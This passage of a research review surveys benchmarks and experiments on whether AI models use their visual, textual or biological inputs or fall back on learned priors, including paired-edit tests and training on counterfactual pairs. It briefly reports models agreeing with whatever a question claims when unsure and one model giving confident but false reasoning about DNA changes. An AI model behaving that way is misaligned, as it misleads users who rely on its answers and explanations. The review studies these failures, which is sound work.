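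When shown only the edited version, GPT-5 was wrong 53.3% of the time, and nearly all of those errors matched the usual answer. The other models showed the same pattern and rarely gave vague or unrelated answers.

Seven of the eight models became more accurate when they saw both versions. Averaged over all eight, accuracy rose from about 38% to 43%, and prior-following errors fell from about 59% to 52%. GPT-5's prior-following errors fell by roughly a sixth.

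A model that avoids a prior-following error may still answer incorrectly. Qwen3-VL-8B's rate of these errors fell by 18.7 points, but its accuracy rose by only 10.1 points because the rest of the drop went to other wrong or unclear answers. On counting questions, its rate of wrongly giving the usual number fell by 23.6 points, and its accuracy also fell by half a point. Most of its overall gain came from the medical scans, where its accuracy rose by 37.2 points.

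The medical scans also explain much of the loss for Gemma-3-12B. Its accuracy on them fell from 66.8% with the edited scan alone to 36.4% with both scans, compared with an average drop of 2.4 points over the other four domains. But the 66.8% may not have reflected good vision, since the model was right on only 31.1% of the unedited scans. A model that tends to report a mismatch whatever the scan looks like would get about these scores on the edited and unedited scans.

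The other models' medical scores call for similar caution. For each of the eight, accuracy on original scans and accuracy on edited scans average below 50%. If both versions have the same question, a model that cannot see the scans can reach 50% by giving the same answer to both.

### Missing parts get harder to report

The next table averages the eight models within each domain.

| Domain | Edited cases | Correct, edited alone | Correct, both | Prior-following errors, edited alone | Prior-following errors, both |
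|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object existence | 160 | 52.8% | 35.4% | 43.3% | 54.5% |
| Counting | 256 | 17.0% | 29.1% | 77.9% | 57.6% |
| Fashion | 455 | 29.5% | 39.4% | 68.4% | 60.5% |
| Industry | 348 | 53.9% | 66.5% | 45.5% | 33.4% |
| Medical | 250 | 34.6% | 42.4% | 59.2% | 55.0% |

Results improved in four domains. Prior-following errors fell most in counting, but it remained the hardest domain even with both pictures. GPT-5 went from 15.1% to 26.7% correct on counting and still gave the usual answer 72.7% of the time.

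On object existence, by contrast, seven models did worse when shown both pictures, and only GPT-5 improved, by 7.3 points. Sun and colleagues suggest that the intact object may cue the model's prior knowledge of what is normal, or that comparing two pictures may be harder. All the edits in this domain remove something, and Alzahrani and colleagues, who tested models on one picture at a time, also found that removals were the harder kind of edit.

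In the most extreme case, InternVL3.5-8B's accuracy on object existence fell from 31.0% to 1.2%, with 88.3% of its answers following the prior. Guessing would have scored far higher on the yes/no and multiple-choice questions, so the model must have made the same kind of mistake almost every time. It may have treated the two pictures as alike. Similarly, a larger InternVL3.5 model rarely reported any difference in DiffSpot.

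### What the comparison can and cannot isolate

Adding the reference picture also changes the task. A model that sees only the edited version reports what that picture shows, while a model that sees both has to compare a detail across them. The gold answer changes too, for example from "three" to "the bird in B has one more wing". GPT-5's gain of 7.8 points therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the reference picture on the model's reliance on its prior.

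The side-by-side question also suggests that something differs, and every pair in PriVE-Bench contains a difference. A model could therefore reject the answer that both pictures are normal and guess what changed. This would lower its prior-following errors even if it used the pictures no better. Qwen3-VL-8B's counting results fit this explanation but don't prove it.

PriVE-Bench lacks two controls that would help to separate these effects. The first is to show two copies of the original and ask the same comparison question. A model that relies on the hint rather than the pictures should report a difference that isn't there. The second is to ask a fixed question, such as "How many wings does the bird in picture B have?", and vary only what accompanies picture B: the original, an unrelated picture or nothing. Any gain specific to the original would then come from having the reference.

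Every condition included a reminder of the usual answer, so the reminder doesn't by itself explain why the conditions differ. But it probably increased errors from prior knowledge in all of them, and a second picture may help more or less without the reminder. Sun and colleagues describe the setting as a stress test that doesn't represent all ordinary use.

The remaining errors are easier to interpret than the gains. GPT-5 gave the answer expected from prior knowledge about 43% of the time, even when shown both pictures and asked to compare them. The hint that something had changed should have made such answers less likely. Seeing the original is not enough to prevent these errors, at least when prompts stress the usual answer.

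The results also come from older models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which date from 2025. Sun and colleagues left out Gemini 3.1 Pro because usage limits prevented a complete run. PriVE-Bench therefore doesn't show how much the leading models of late 2026 would gain from a second picture.

### Crops and zoomed views

Sun and colleagues also tried to help the models see the edited picture better without showing the original. A crop enlarges the relevant part. A zoom panel keeps the whole picture and adds an enlarged view of that part. These are cleaner tests than adding the original because the question and the gold answer stay the same. The table compares the changes in accuracy, in percentage points relative to the edited version alone.

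| Model | Both versions | Crop | Zoom panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +7.8 | +4.5 | +4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.7 | +10.1 | +11.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +10.1 | −2.5 | −1.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | +9.5 | −2.2 | −2.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | +4.4 | −2.4 | +0.5 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | +4.0 | −5.7 | −8.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −8.0 | −7.2 | −5.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +11.4 | −1.6 | −0.7 |

Claude Sonnet 4 gained almost nothing from seeing the original as a normal example for comparison, but it gained more than 10 points from a larger view of the detail. Most of the open models showed the reverse pattern. The two kinds of help are evidently different, and models differ in which they can use.

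The effect of close-up views also varied by domain. Crops raised accuracy by 4.4 points on industry items, where the altered object is easy to inspect up close. Both views lowered accuracy on counting. The zoom panel, the better of the two, lowered it by 3.1 points, whereas adding the original had raised it by 12.1. The counting errors therefore don't seem to come mainly from parts being too small to see. On medical scans, zoom panels cut prior-following errors by 10.5 points, but only half of that reduction became correct answers.

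These views also gave the models more help than they would normally have. Sun and colleagues prepared the views in advance around the known location of the edit, so the models didn't have to decide where to look. The gains for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 show what they can do with a well-placed close-up, but not whether they would have chosen it themselves.

### Can models compare two pictures at all?

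A reference picture helps little if the model can't compare two pictures. Four other benchmarks test this ability, mostly with changes that don't contradict prior knowledge. For instance, nobody expects a heading to have a particular font size, so a model that misses a change in size has failed to compare the pictures.

Of the benchmarks described earlier, VDiff-Bench uses multiple-choice questions and DiffSpot uses open answers. *VLM-SubtleBench* (Kim, Lee and Park, 2026) contains about 13,000 multiple-choice questions on pairs of similar images. The questions cover ten kinds of difference, including which face shows a stronger emotion, which video frame came first and which object has disappeared. The images include photographs, video game scenes, factory parts, aerial views and chest X-rays.

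*SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,000 pairs made by editing photographs. The researchers changed an object's color, removed an object or moved one. Of the pairs, 2,000 have one difference and 1,000 have two to five. People checked the edits and wrote the reference descriptions.

A dash in the table means that the study reports no such result.

| Benchmark | Models tested | Best result | People | Without the images | Pairs with no difference |
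|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDiff-Bench | 11 | 89.6% correct | – | 38.2%, from the options' style | None |
| DiffSpot | 13 | 40.7% of changes found | – | – | 500 |
| VLM-SubtleBench | 12 | 77.8% correct | 95.5% | – | – |
| SPD-Faith Bench | 12 | 58.3% of described differences correct | – | – | None |

The percentages aren't comparable across rows because choosing the true statement from four options is much easier than finding and describing a small change on a web page. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score on both VDiff-Bench (89.6%) and DiffSpot (40.7%).

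#### How far models are from people

Only VLM-SubtleBench has a human score for comparison. People answered 95.5% of a sample of 1,000 questions correctly. The best model, GPT-5 with extended reasoning, scored 77.8% on the full test, where random guessing would give 43.3%. After the chance score is subtracted from both, the model's score is about two thirds of the human score.

The gap between the model and people depends heavily on the kind of difference. The model matched people on emotions (93.1% against 93.0%), but it scored 59.9% against their 95.0% on changes in position and 60.2% against their 93.0% on the order of two video frames, where guessing would give 50%. These are 2025 models, so the gap may be smaller now. Without a run that removes the images, it's unclear how much the wording of the questions could account for the models' scores.

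Kim and colleagues also tested different ways of presenting the images to GPT-5 without extended reasoning. Joining the two images into one wide picture lowered its average score from 71.3% to 68.2%, and its score on questions about quantity from 72.6% to 64.8%. Asking it to describe the differences before answering didn't help, because its first response was often that there was no difference.

Marking the areas where the pixels differed most had almost no effect on the average, but it raised the score on appearing and disappearing objects from 75.4% to 86.5%. A missing object seems to be easier for a model to report when its location is marked. In PriVE-Bench, by contrast, crops of the edited picture lowered accuracy on missing parts by 4.3 points. A crop enlarges an area but doesn't show that it differs from another picture.

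Another experiment gives some evidence that the models gain from having both images at once. Kim and colleagues had the model list the objects in each image separately, then answer the question from the two lists alone. On questions about objects that appear or disappear, it scored 63.2%, compared with 75.4% when it had the images. But the lists may have left out the object that mattered, so direct comparison may not explain the whole difference. For judgments of image quality, written descriptions with a rating from 1 to 10 worked as well as the images.

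#### High scores that hide blind spots

On VDiff-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Doubao Seed 1.6 Vision all scored between 87.7% and 89.6%, which is too close to rank them reliably. So current models can often identify which of several statements about two pictures is true.

Models were again weak on objects that appear or disappear. None scored above 79.6%, although the best scores in seven other categories were above 90%. GPT-5.4 scored 61.7%, almost the same as the 61.2% that Wan and colleagues got using only the style of the answer options. Its score is therefore poor evidence that it compared the objects, though it doesn't show that GPT-5.4 used style clues.

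Grok 4.3 identified 96.4% of changes in motion or pose but only 15.3% of changes in texture and 5.3% of changes in noise or resolution. On the noise questions, it chose "no difference" 79.3% of the time, even though the prompt asked for the option that describes a real difference. Five other models answered every noise question correctly, so models could detect the changes. A prior about the subject can't explain Grok's errors on these questions, because graininess doesn't depend on what the picture shows.

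#### Missing changes and inventing them

DiffSpot is the only one of the four with a substantial set of identical pairs, so it can show whether a model detects real changes or just reports many. The table lists seven of the 13 models tested on DiffSpot.

| Model | Real changes found | Identical pairs reported as different |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.7% | 1.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.4% | 12.8% |
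| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.4% | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.2% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.5% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3.5-VL-397B | 30.1% | 3.4% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 17.1% | 24.2% |

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 missed more than two thirds of the changes but almost never reported one that wasn't there. Kimi K2.5 found somewhat more changes but also reported a difference in about one in eight identical pairs. Without the identical pairs, Kimi K2.5 would look better than the other two models.

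Zhang and colleagues told the models that a change "may have been made" between the screenshots because, they explain, stating that something had changed leads models to report more differences that don't exist. The same concern applies to PriVE-Bench, which has no identical pairs for measuring how often models would invent a difference.

The detection rate depended heavily on the type of change. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 87.0% of the changes that rearranged a row of items, and Claude Opus 4.7 found 70.3% of the changes to wording, but the median model found only 4.0% of the changes to line spacing. The low totals show that models miss many small differences. Without a human score, we can't tell how far they fall short of a careful person, and some of the hardest changes may be difficult for people too.

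#### When the wording changes the answer

SPD-Faith Bench tests whether models judge a pair of pictures consistently. Lv and colleagues asked whether the two pictures were the same and, separately, whether they were different. GPT-4o contradicted itself by answering "yes" to both questions on 5.0% of the easy pairs and 22.8% of the hard ones, which contain more objects and smaller differences. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate rose from 16.5% to 37.5%. Lv and colleagues conclude that when these models can't make out the difference, they tend to agree with the claim in the question.

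Some smaller models contradicted themselves less on the hard pairs because they missed more of the differences. Every pair contains a difference, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B said that the pictures were the same for 76.0% of the easy pairs and 90.1% of the hard ones, while its contradictions fell from 23.0% to 12.2%. A model can therefore give consistent answers without comparing the pictures successfully.

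Models are also better at noticing that something changed than at describing it. On the pairs with several differences, GLM-4.5V scored 92.5% for detecting differences, but only 58.3% of the differences it described were real. For GPT-4o, the figures were 82.0% and 39.3%. Lv and colleagues call this "seeing but lying", which overstates their evidence. The detection score is uncertain because the formula in the appendix can't produce the values reported for five of the 12 models. The follow-up prompt also presented each model's own earlier count as the actual number of differences to find, which encourages the model to make some up if its count was too high.

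## Does the method work for text and biological data?

Text can also contain a detail that determines the answer. In a sentence from MATRES, a dataset about the order of events, an astronaut "followed a normal progression once she was picked" by NASA, so the selection came first. Changing only the word "once" to "before" reverses the order.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) made small edits like this for ten datasets. WIQA's questions only describe a change, whereas these edits change the input itself. An original and its edited versions form a contrast set. Because a set can contain several edited versions, the main measure is consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets every version right, including the original. When each set has only two versions, this equals pair accuracy. Researchers who knew the datasets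 well wrote the edits, without selecting those that a particular model failed.

The table shows five of the ten datasets. The first two score columns for DROP and Quoref give partial credit.

| Dataset | Task | Originals | Edited versions | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Is a movie review positive or negative? | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a paragraph | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
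| DROP | Counting, sorting and arithmetic over a passage | 79.9% | 54.2% | 39.0% |
| Quoref | Working out who or what a passage refers to | 70.5% | 55.4% | 29.9% |
| UD English | Which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% |

Each IMDb set is a single pair of reviews with opposite labels. The three scores show that the model, BERT, got both reviews wrong in almost no pairs, so it must have given both reviews the same label in about 22% of them.

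In the grammar task in the last row, the model must decide which word a phrase starting with "with" belongs to. The phrase belongs to "talks" in "demanded talks with local US commanders", but to "demanded" in "demanded talks with great urgency". The model got exactly one version right in about 76% of the pairs. Gardner and colleagues conclude that it mostly relied on a prior about which word "with" usually attaches to and ignored the rest of the phrase.

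Some of the drops may have occurred because the edited questions are harder. When the researchers tested themselves, their scores barely changed on IMDb but fell from 95.2% to 88.4% on Quoref, almost half as much as the model's score did. Some DROP edits add reasoning steps, but the model did better on those (67.5%) than on edits that reorder events (47.3%). Other edits change the question instead of the passage, so the wording may help a model guess the correct answer. The models date from 2020 or earlier, so their scores are poor evidence about current models.

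### Passages that contradict what a model has learned

*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) edits passages to contradict a model's knowledge. Its software finds questions whose answer is a name, date or number and replaces that answer throughout the passage, usually with another of the same kind. For a question about who the US fought in World War I, it changes "Germany" to "Taiwan" in the passage. The gold answer is then "Taiwan", and "Germany" is a prior-following error.

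The main measure covers only questions that the model answered correctly with the original passage:

memorization ratio = original answers ÷ (original answers + substituted answers)

Suppose a model gives the original answer on 20 of 100 edited passages, the substituted answer on 50 and some other answer on 30. Its ratio is 20 ÷ 70, or about 29%, although half of its answers are wrong.

Longpre and colleagues trained T5, a language model, on a set of search questions. Its ratio was 29.5% on the training questions and 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in training, but only 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not. The model was therefore mostly repeating answers it had learned in this training. On the first two groups of questions, the ratio rose from under 15% for the smallest T5 model to at least 50% for the largest.

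The model also relied more on memory when fewer of its training passages contained the answer. A search system had chosen the passages, and many didn't contain it. Training only on passages that contained the answer largely removed this reliance, as did adding edited passages to the training data.

Human graders found 84% of the automatically edited passages fluent, compared with 98% of the originals. They picked out the intended answer in 82% of the edited passages and 91% of the originals, so some of the model's answers that differed from the intended one may be due to faulty passages.

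#### Long documents

Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LastingBench*, applied a similar method to four benchmarks with long documents. In a blind baseline, GPT-4o answered 41% of HotpotQA questions correctly without the documents. The researchers then located the evidence for questions that a model seemed to have memorized and rewrote it to support a different answer, for example by changing "Dubai" to "Mars".

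On HotpotQA, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 69% to 45% and DeepSeek-V3's from 72% to 42%. On MuSiQue, where models had the lowest blind scores, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 51% to 39%, but the accuracy of the small model Qwen2.5-7B rose from 23% to 33%.

Fang and colleagues attribute the drops to memorization. That probably explains part of them, but the accuracy scores don't show how many of the wrong answers matched the original ones. The method also rewrites only the parts of a document that a search step selects, so other parts may still support the original answer. Even a model that used the whole document could then reasonably give either answer.

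#### Newer models

Recent models nearly always follow a short statement that contradicts the facts. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put one false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. For the best-known third of the subjects, four of the five models tested still gave the false answer at least 94% of the time, while Llama 4 Maverick gave it 72% of the time.

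The rates fell when the model gave its own answer first and then received the sentence as a new source in the same conversation. Claude followed the sentence 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. Llama followed it for 84.6% of the least-known subjects but only 53.8% of the best-known ones. Many models in VisualFLIP also kept their first answer when the edited picture came later in the same conversation.

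Jeripity Venkata suggests that older models tended to give the original answer even after a passage was edited because replacing a single name leaves the rest of the passage consistent with that answer. That is plausible, but the older models were also weaker and trained differently. The new test is easier too, since the model only has to copy an answer from the sentence just before the question.

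In a further test, the instructions also changed the results. Models followed the false sentence almost every time when told to use only the document, but 6 to 71% of the time, depending on the model, when told to use their own knowledge. A paired text question should therefore state which source to use. "How many wings does this bird have?" clearly refers to the picture, but "Who did the US fight in World War I?" could refer to the passage or to history, and "Germany" is the historically correct answer.

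Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) used longer passages and harder questions in *MemoReason*. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles, wrote 12 questions about each and made ten fictitious versions of it by replacing the people, places, dates and numbers. Rules kept each version coherent. For example, the dead and injured still had to add up to the stated number of casualties.

All nine models did worse on the fictitious versions when a question required reasoning and its answer changed with the replacements. GPT-OSS-20B lost 7.0 percentage points on these questions. The largest loss on any one type of reasoning was 15.7 points, for a small OLMo model. But when models answered incorrectly on a fictitious version, they rarely gave the answer from the real article.

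This shows that accuracy can fall on edited text without prior-following errors. We can't conclude that models would resist a familiar answer, though, because a question about an invented space program gives them little reason to recall Apollo. GPT-OSS-20B also lost 7.0 points on questions that only require finding a stated fact, and 3.3 points on reasoning questions whose answers were the same in both versions. Unfamiliar content seems to make a passage somewhat harder to use even when the question requires no reasoning or the answer hasn't changed.

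### Swapping one part of a two-part input

Writing good edits takes time. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) propose an automatic alternative for tasks with two-part inputs. In one such task, a model receives two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral").

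Their attentiveness test replaces the first sentence with one from a random other example. The two sentences are then almost always unrelated, so the correct label becomes "neutral". The test uses only examples that the model originally gave another label:

attentiveness = changed predictions ÷ all predictions tested

For instance, "The other men shuffled" implies "The other men were shuffled around", but "The dog barked" does not. If a model still reports an implication after "The dog barked" replaces "The other men shuffled", it has probably relied only on the sentence that stayed the same.

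On RTE, a small dataset of this kind, the ten models that scored clearly better than guessing changed 97 to 100% of their predictions. On the larger MNLI, 12 models changed only 46.9 to 81.8%. GPT-3 changed 92.9% of its MNLI predictions with no worked examples in its prompt, but 62.0% with three sets of examples, even though the examples raised its ordinary accuracy.

Elazar and colleagues also trained models on only one part of the input, to see how much that part reveals about the answer. On MNLI, the best one scored 61.7%, well above the 35.4% for always choosing the most common label. One-part models also did very well on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, yet models trained on both parts changed at least 97.6% of their predictions after a swap. A dataset can therefore contain a shortcut that the full model doesn't rely on.

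For VQA v2, the photograph benchmark with balanced pairs, the researchers swapped the image and the question separately. The model BLIP changed 65.1% of its answers when the image changed and 89.6% when the question changed. The researchers conclude that models are more attentive to images than to text, but by their own measure this result indicates more attention to text. In a hand check, some yes/no answers were still correct after the image swap, which explains part of the difference.

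The test is an easy first check, but a random swap changes far more than a small edit would. A model can pass by detecting that the two sentences share no words, without processing their meaning. The test also fails when randomly paired sentences are related. The researchers excluded a dataset built from image captions because "neutral" was correct for only 70% of the swapped pairs they checked.

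### Six models for DNA, proteins and cells

Biological reasoning models connect a language model to biological data such as DNA. Usually, a separate encoder processes the data first, and the prompt also contains text about the gene or protein. In *When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?*, Fang, Fesser and colleagues (2026) tested six of these models in October 2026.

BioReason is given a task that resembles a side-by-side question. It receives a reference DNA sequence and a variant with a small change, and has to name the disease that the variant contributes to. The prompt also includes the gene, the chromosome and a description of the biological pathway involved.

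Fang and colleagues shuffled the letters of both sequences, which removes the meaningful difference between them but keeps their length and composition. BioReason's accuracy on 1,449 questions was 84.7% before and after, so the original DNA did not make its answers more accurate. Shuffling changed 101 answers (7.0%), of which 35 went from right to wrong, 36 from wrong to right and 30 from one wrong answer to another.

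The researchers also combined the DNA from one question with the text from another, so that the two pointed to different diseases. BioReason gave the disease that matched the text in 97.9% of these cases. The next table compares the six models.

| Model | Biological input | Text during training | Score, intact → shuffled | Followed in conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioReason | Two DNA sequences | Gene and pathway, always | 84.7% → 84.7% | Text, 97.9% |
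| BioReason-Pro | Protein sequence | Predicted functions and protein family, always | 0.855 → 0.856 | Text, 99.7% |
| ChatNT | DNA sequence | Nothing about the particular sequence | 98.8% → 50.2% | Not tested |
| Prot2Text-V2 | Protein sequence | Name and organism, each hidden 80% of the time | Down 0.177 without the text | Sequence, 97.0% |
| C2S-Scale 27B | List of a cell's genes, most active first | No other text about the cell | 44.6% → 35.1% | Gene list, 93.7% |
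| CellWhisperer | Gene activity in a cell | Conversations that always came with the cell's data | 0.98 → 0.53 | Cell data, 96.1% |

The scores use different measures, so they can only be compared within a row. ChatNT's scores are for finding one kind of site where cells cut and rejoin genetic messages. Half of the original sequences contain such a site, and shuffling would normally destroy it, so a model that correctly answered "no" for every shuffled sequence would also score about 50%. The drop therefore shows that ChatNT responds to the DNA, but not that it fails on shuffled sequences. CellWhisperer's scores come from one of five collections of cells and measure how well a cell's data indicate its correct type, compared with data from other cells.

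BioReason-Pro's text input includes function predictions that another model made from the same protein sequence, so BioReason-Pro can score well by copying them. Shuffling the sequence changed its output for 46.8% of 14,102 proteins, but about as many outputs got better (11.2%) as got worse (10.8%).

#### Why two DNA sequences don't force a comparison

BioReason can answer most questions from the gene's name, without the DNA. A table listing the most common disease for each gene in the training data gave the correct answer to 93.2% of the benchmark's test questions. On another held-out set of 145 questions, the table scored 91.7%, about the same as a BioReason model trained for that set (90.1%).

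A model given two inputs to compare can still ignore them if the surrounding text reveals the answer. A paired test needs groups of questions with the same text but different DNA and different correct diseases. Only 165 of the 1,449 questions (11%) belong to such groups. Even there, always choosing the most common disease in each group would be correct for at least 72% of the questions, so the groups are far from balanced.

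These 165 questions also show whether the DNA would help. A simple classifier trained on the encoder's output scored 73.6%, compared with 70.8% for a predictor that used only the text. The difference is about five questions, so the evidence that BioReason neglects useful information on this task is weak. The evidence is stronger for BioReason-Pro. Among proteins of the same family, a similar classifier was better than the full model at identifying those that bind to DNA.

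Higher accuracy didn't mean greater use of the DNA. Reinforcement learning raised BioReason's score from 82.3% to 84.7%, but shuffling the DNA lowered the earlier version's score by only 0.9 points and didn't lower the later version's. Across 42 versions of BioReason, the more accurate ones didn't consistently gain more from the real DNA.

BioReason's written reasoning was also misleading. It begins by stating which DNA letter changed, but on the 145 held-out questions the final version always reported a change from T to C, even after shuffling. This was right for 8 of the 111 variants in which a single letter had been replaced. The confident detail resembles the mirages that vision-language models produce without an image.

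During training, the two models that followed the text always received text that helped predict the answer. The other four received no such text or often had it hidden. This fits Longpre and colleagues' finding that training passages affect how much a model relies on memory. But Fang and colleagues present the pattern only as an observation, because the six models also differ in size, design and task. A direct test would train the same model twice and hide the text in only one run.

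#### An extra training task

The researchers also tried to make BioReason use the DNA. They replaced the written reasoning in its training examples with one line that names the changed letters, followed by the disease. They did this with short sequences of 257 letters and long ones of 2,048. The table shows accuracy on the 145 held-out questions. The scores for shuffled DNA are calculated from the reported differences.

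| Training | Disease, real DNA | Disease, shuffled DNA | Changed letters, real DNA | Changed letters, shuffled DNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, long sequences | 90.1% | 89.9% | 8.0% | 7.5% |
| Extra task, short sequences | 97.0% | 94.9% | 67.1% | 12.2% |
| Extra task, long sequences | 98.4% | 95.6% | 53.1% | 9.9% |

The extra task made the model use the DNA to name the changed letters, but hardly at all to name the disease. Disease accuracy rose, but most of the gain remained when the DNA was shuffled. The gain may have come from replacing long explanations with one short line.

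The model also seems to have memorized particular sequences. For 135 of the 145 questions, the same pair of sequences had appeared in training with a different prompt. On 72 questions with new sequences, drawn from the held-out and validation sets, the two versions correctly named the changed letters only 14.8% and 10.6% of the time. Always naming the most common change would have scored 11.1%.

### Same question, different stored records

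*Knowing the Store* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) applies the separate format to AI agents with long-term memory. Such an agent may find an old plan in its records and miss that the user later cancelled it. One question is what the user should expect on their next trip to Carnival in Brazil. The trip is still planned in one version of the records, cancelled in another, and never mentioned in a third.

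The benchmark has 148 questions with three versions each. Before looking up any record, the model estimates how likely it is that the records contain outdated information that would make the answer wrong. It sees only a summary with the number of active, replaced, cancelled and expired records and a list of topics. The score is the probability that the model gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen version with such information than to one without it. A model that sees only the question scores 0.50, because the question is worded the same way in all three versions.

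The standard summary lists the topics of replaced records but gives only the number of cancelled and expired ones. With this summary, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.76, and GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.84 to 0.85. These scores show that the models used the summary. But a program that only measures how similar the question is to the listed topics scored 0.77, and none of the five models reliably beat it on questions about replaced records.

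The summary contained another clue in questions about replaced records. The version with the outdated information always had a longer list of replaced topics than the other two, so a program could identify it from the length alone. Mullick and Tüzün therefore added a fourth version with an equally long list and the same counts, but a different topic listed as replaced. The models still gave the correct version a higher estimate at least 88% of the time, so they weren't relying only on length. The topic-matching program reached 95%, and no model reliably did better.

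The models' advantage became clearer when the researchers padded the list to 60 topics. On questions about replaced records, the program's score fell from 0.92 to 0.74, while Luna's and Sol's scores fell by only 0.06 to 0.07. Sol reliably outscored the program even when the list lengths and counts matched. All the records were synthetic, and the researchers didn't test whether better estimates would lead an agent to give better answers.

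## Does training on pairs make models use the input?

Pairs can be used for training as well as testing. If every bird in the training data has two wings, a model can learn to answer "two" without using the photographs. Adding a copy of each photograph with a third wing makes that answer wrong half the time. Researchers have tried this with text since 2020 and, more recently, with video. The trained models do much better on new pairs with the same kind of edit, but gains on other kinds of edit and on ordinary benchmarks are smaller and less consistent.

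### Rewritten text

In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2020), Divyansh Kaushik, Eduard Hovy and Zachary Lipton had people turn positive movie reviews negative, and negative ones positive, with as few changes as possible. Classifiers trained on only the originals or only the rewritten reviews did badly on the other set. Classifiers trained on both sets did well on both.

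Later in 2020, William Huang, Haokun Liu and Samuel Bowman tested whether such training helps on other data. They used a task in which a model decides whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Adding rewritten examples did not help models generalize better than a similar number of ordinary examples did, and it sometimes made them less robust.

One explanation, offered by Nitish Joshi and He He in 2022, is that editors change only some of the features that could decide a label, so a model trained on their edits learns those features and may neglect the rest. For example, if editors reverse reviews by swapping "great" and "terrible", the model may not learn that "I left halfway through" is a complaint.

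A newer paper, *COFFEQA* (Kehelella and Dutta, 2026), found modest gains from training on pairs. It trained small language models to imitate larger ones on just 16 to 256 reading questions. One training set used only original passages. The other used half as many originals, each paired with a copy that GPT-4o-mini had edited to support a different answer. The table shows the average gain from using pairs, in points of F1, a score that gives partial credit for overlapping words.

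| Test | T5 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Five datasets also used for training | +2.9 | +1.5 |
| Three other datasets | +1.2 | +0.7 |
| Passages with a substituted answer | +2.8 | +4.3 |

Qwen2.5 gained most on substituted answers, which suggests that it learned to follow the passage more closely. T5 gained about as much on ordinary passages as on substituted answers, so its result does not suggest the same. The comparison may also overstate the benefit of pairs. Both versions used originals on which the larger model was least certain, which Kehelella and Dutta had found to be poor training material, and the version without edits contained twice as many of them.

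### Edited videos

For video, Huang and colleagues built DualityVidQA from real clips and edited copies. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 104,000 questions and answers about 25,000 pairs. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on 20,000 pairs in which the same question has a different correct answer for each video.

In the second stage, the model produced 16 answers for each video and earned a reward for each correct one. This kind of training favors answers that beat the group's average, so a video teaches the model most when some answers are right and others wrong. If p is the share of correct answers, the average strength of the learning signal is

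2 × √(p × (1 − p))

Suppose 90% of the answers are correct for the original video and 50% for the edited one. The signals are then 0.6 and 1. Huang and colleagues rescale both to their mean, 0.8, so that the two videos contribute equally.

On the 600 held-out pairs, pair accuracy rose from 52.8% to 58.7% after the first stage and to 76.8% after the second. Accuracy rose from 59.9% to 80.1% on edited videos and from 91.7% to 95.8% on originals. The rescaling itself contributed little, since two standard reinforcement learning methods starting from the same fine-tuned model reached 74.6% and 74.8%.

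Zhao and colleagues used far fewer pairs. They trained InternVL2.5-8B on 660 pairs from PriorPair, their collection of impossible and unexpected events, and tested it on the other 168. The model learns to write down what it observes and explain it before giving a verdict, and both videos in a pair contribute to the same update. The next table shows the effect of each part of this method separately. Every trained version used the same videos.

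| Training | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 13.1% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 29.2% |
| Both videos in one update | 34.5% |
| Written observations | 36.3% |
| Written observations, with a random partner in the update | 42.9% |
| Written observations, with the matching partner | 45.8% |

Plain fine-tuning accounts for about half of the gain. The full method raised accuracy on edited videos from 13.1% to 50.6% but lowered it on originals from 98.8% to 92.3%. The trained model reported unusual events more often, sometimes when none had happened.

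### Clips transformed by a program

In *V-JEPA-LM*, Kim, Kim and Choi (2026) mostly used software to reverse, mirror, cut, repeat or change the speed of public video clips, rather than using generated edits. The correct answer follows from the change. For example, a clip of someone opening a rice cooker, played backwards, shows someone closing it. The resulting 509,000 questions made up about 6% of the examples drawn during training, and most of the rest were ordinary captions and questions.

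Only 29% of these questions have a partner from the same clip with a different answer. For the others, the software balances the answers so that, on average, the scene doesn't reveal which one is correct.

The model receives video through V-JEPA 2.1, an encoder trained on video without text. Before it was trained on the new questions, the model failed to use information that the encoder provided. Kim and colleagues tested whether it could tell if one copy of a clip played faster than, slower than or at the same speed as another. A simple classifier trained on the encoder's output was right 86.7% of the time, but a model trained only on ordinary captions and questions scored 33.7%, about the same as guessing. A model also trained on the new questions scored 92.8%.

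The same training worked less well with SigLIP, an encoder that processes each frame separately. After training, the SigLIP version scored 55.7% on these questions, compared with 98.7% for the V-JEPA version. Paired training can teach a language model to use information, but it helps less when that information is hard to extract from the encoder's output.

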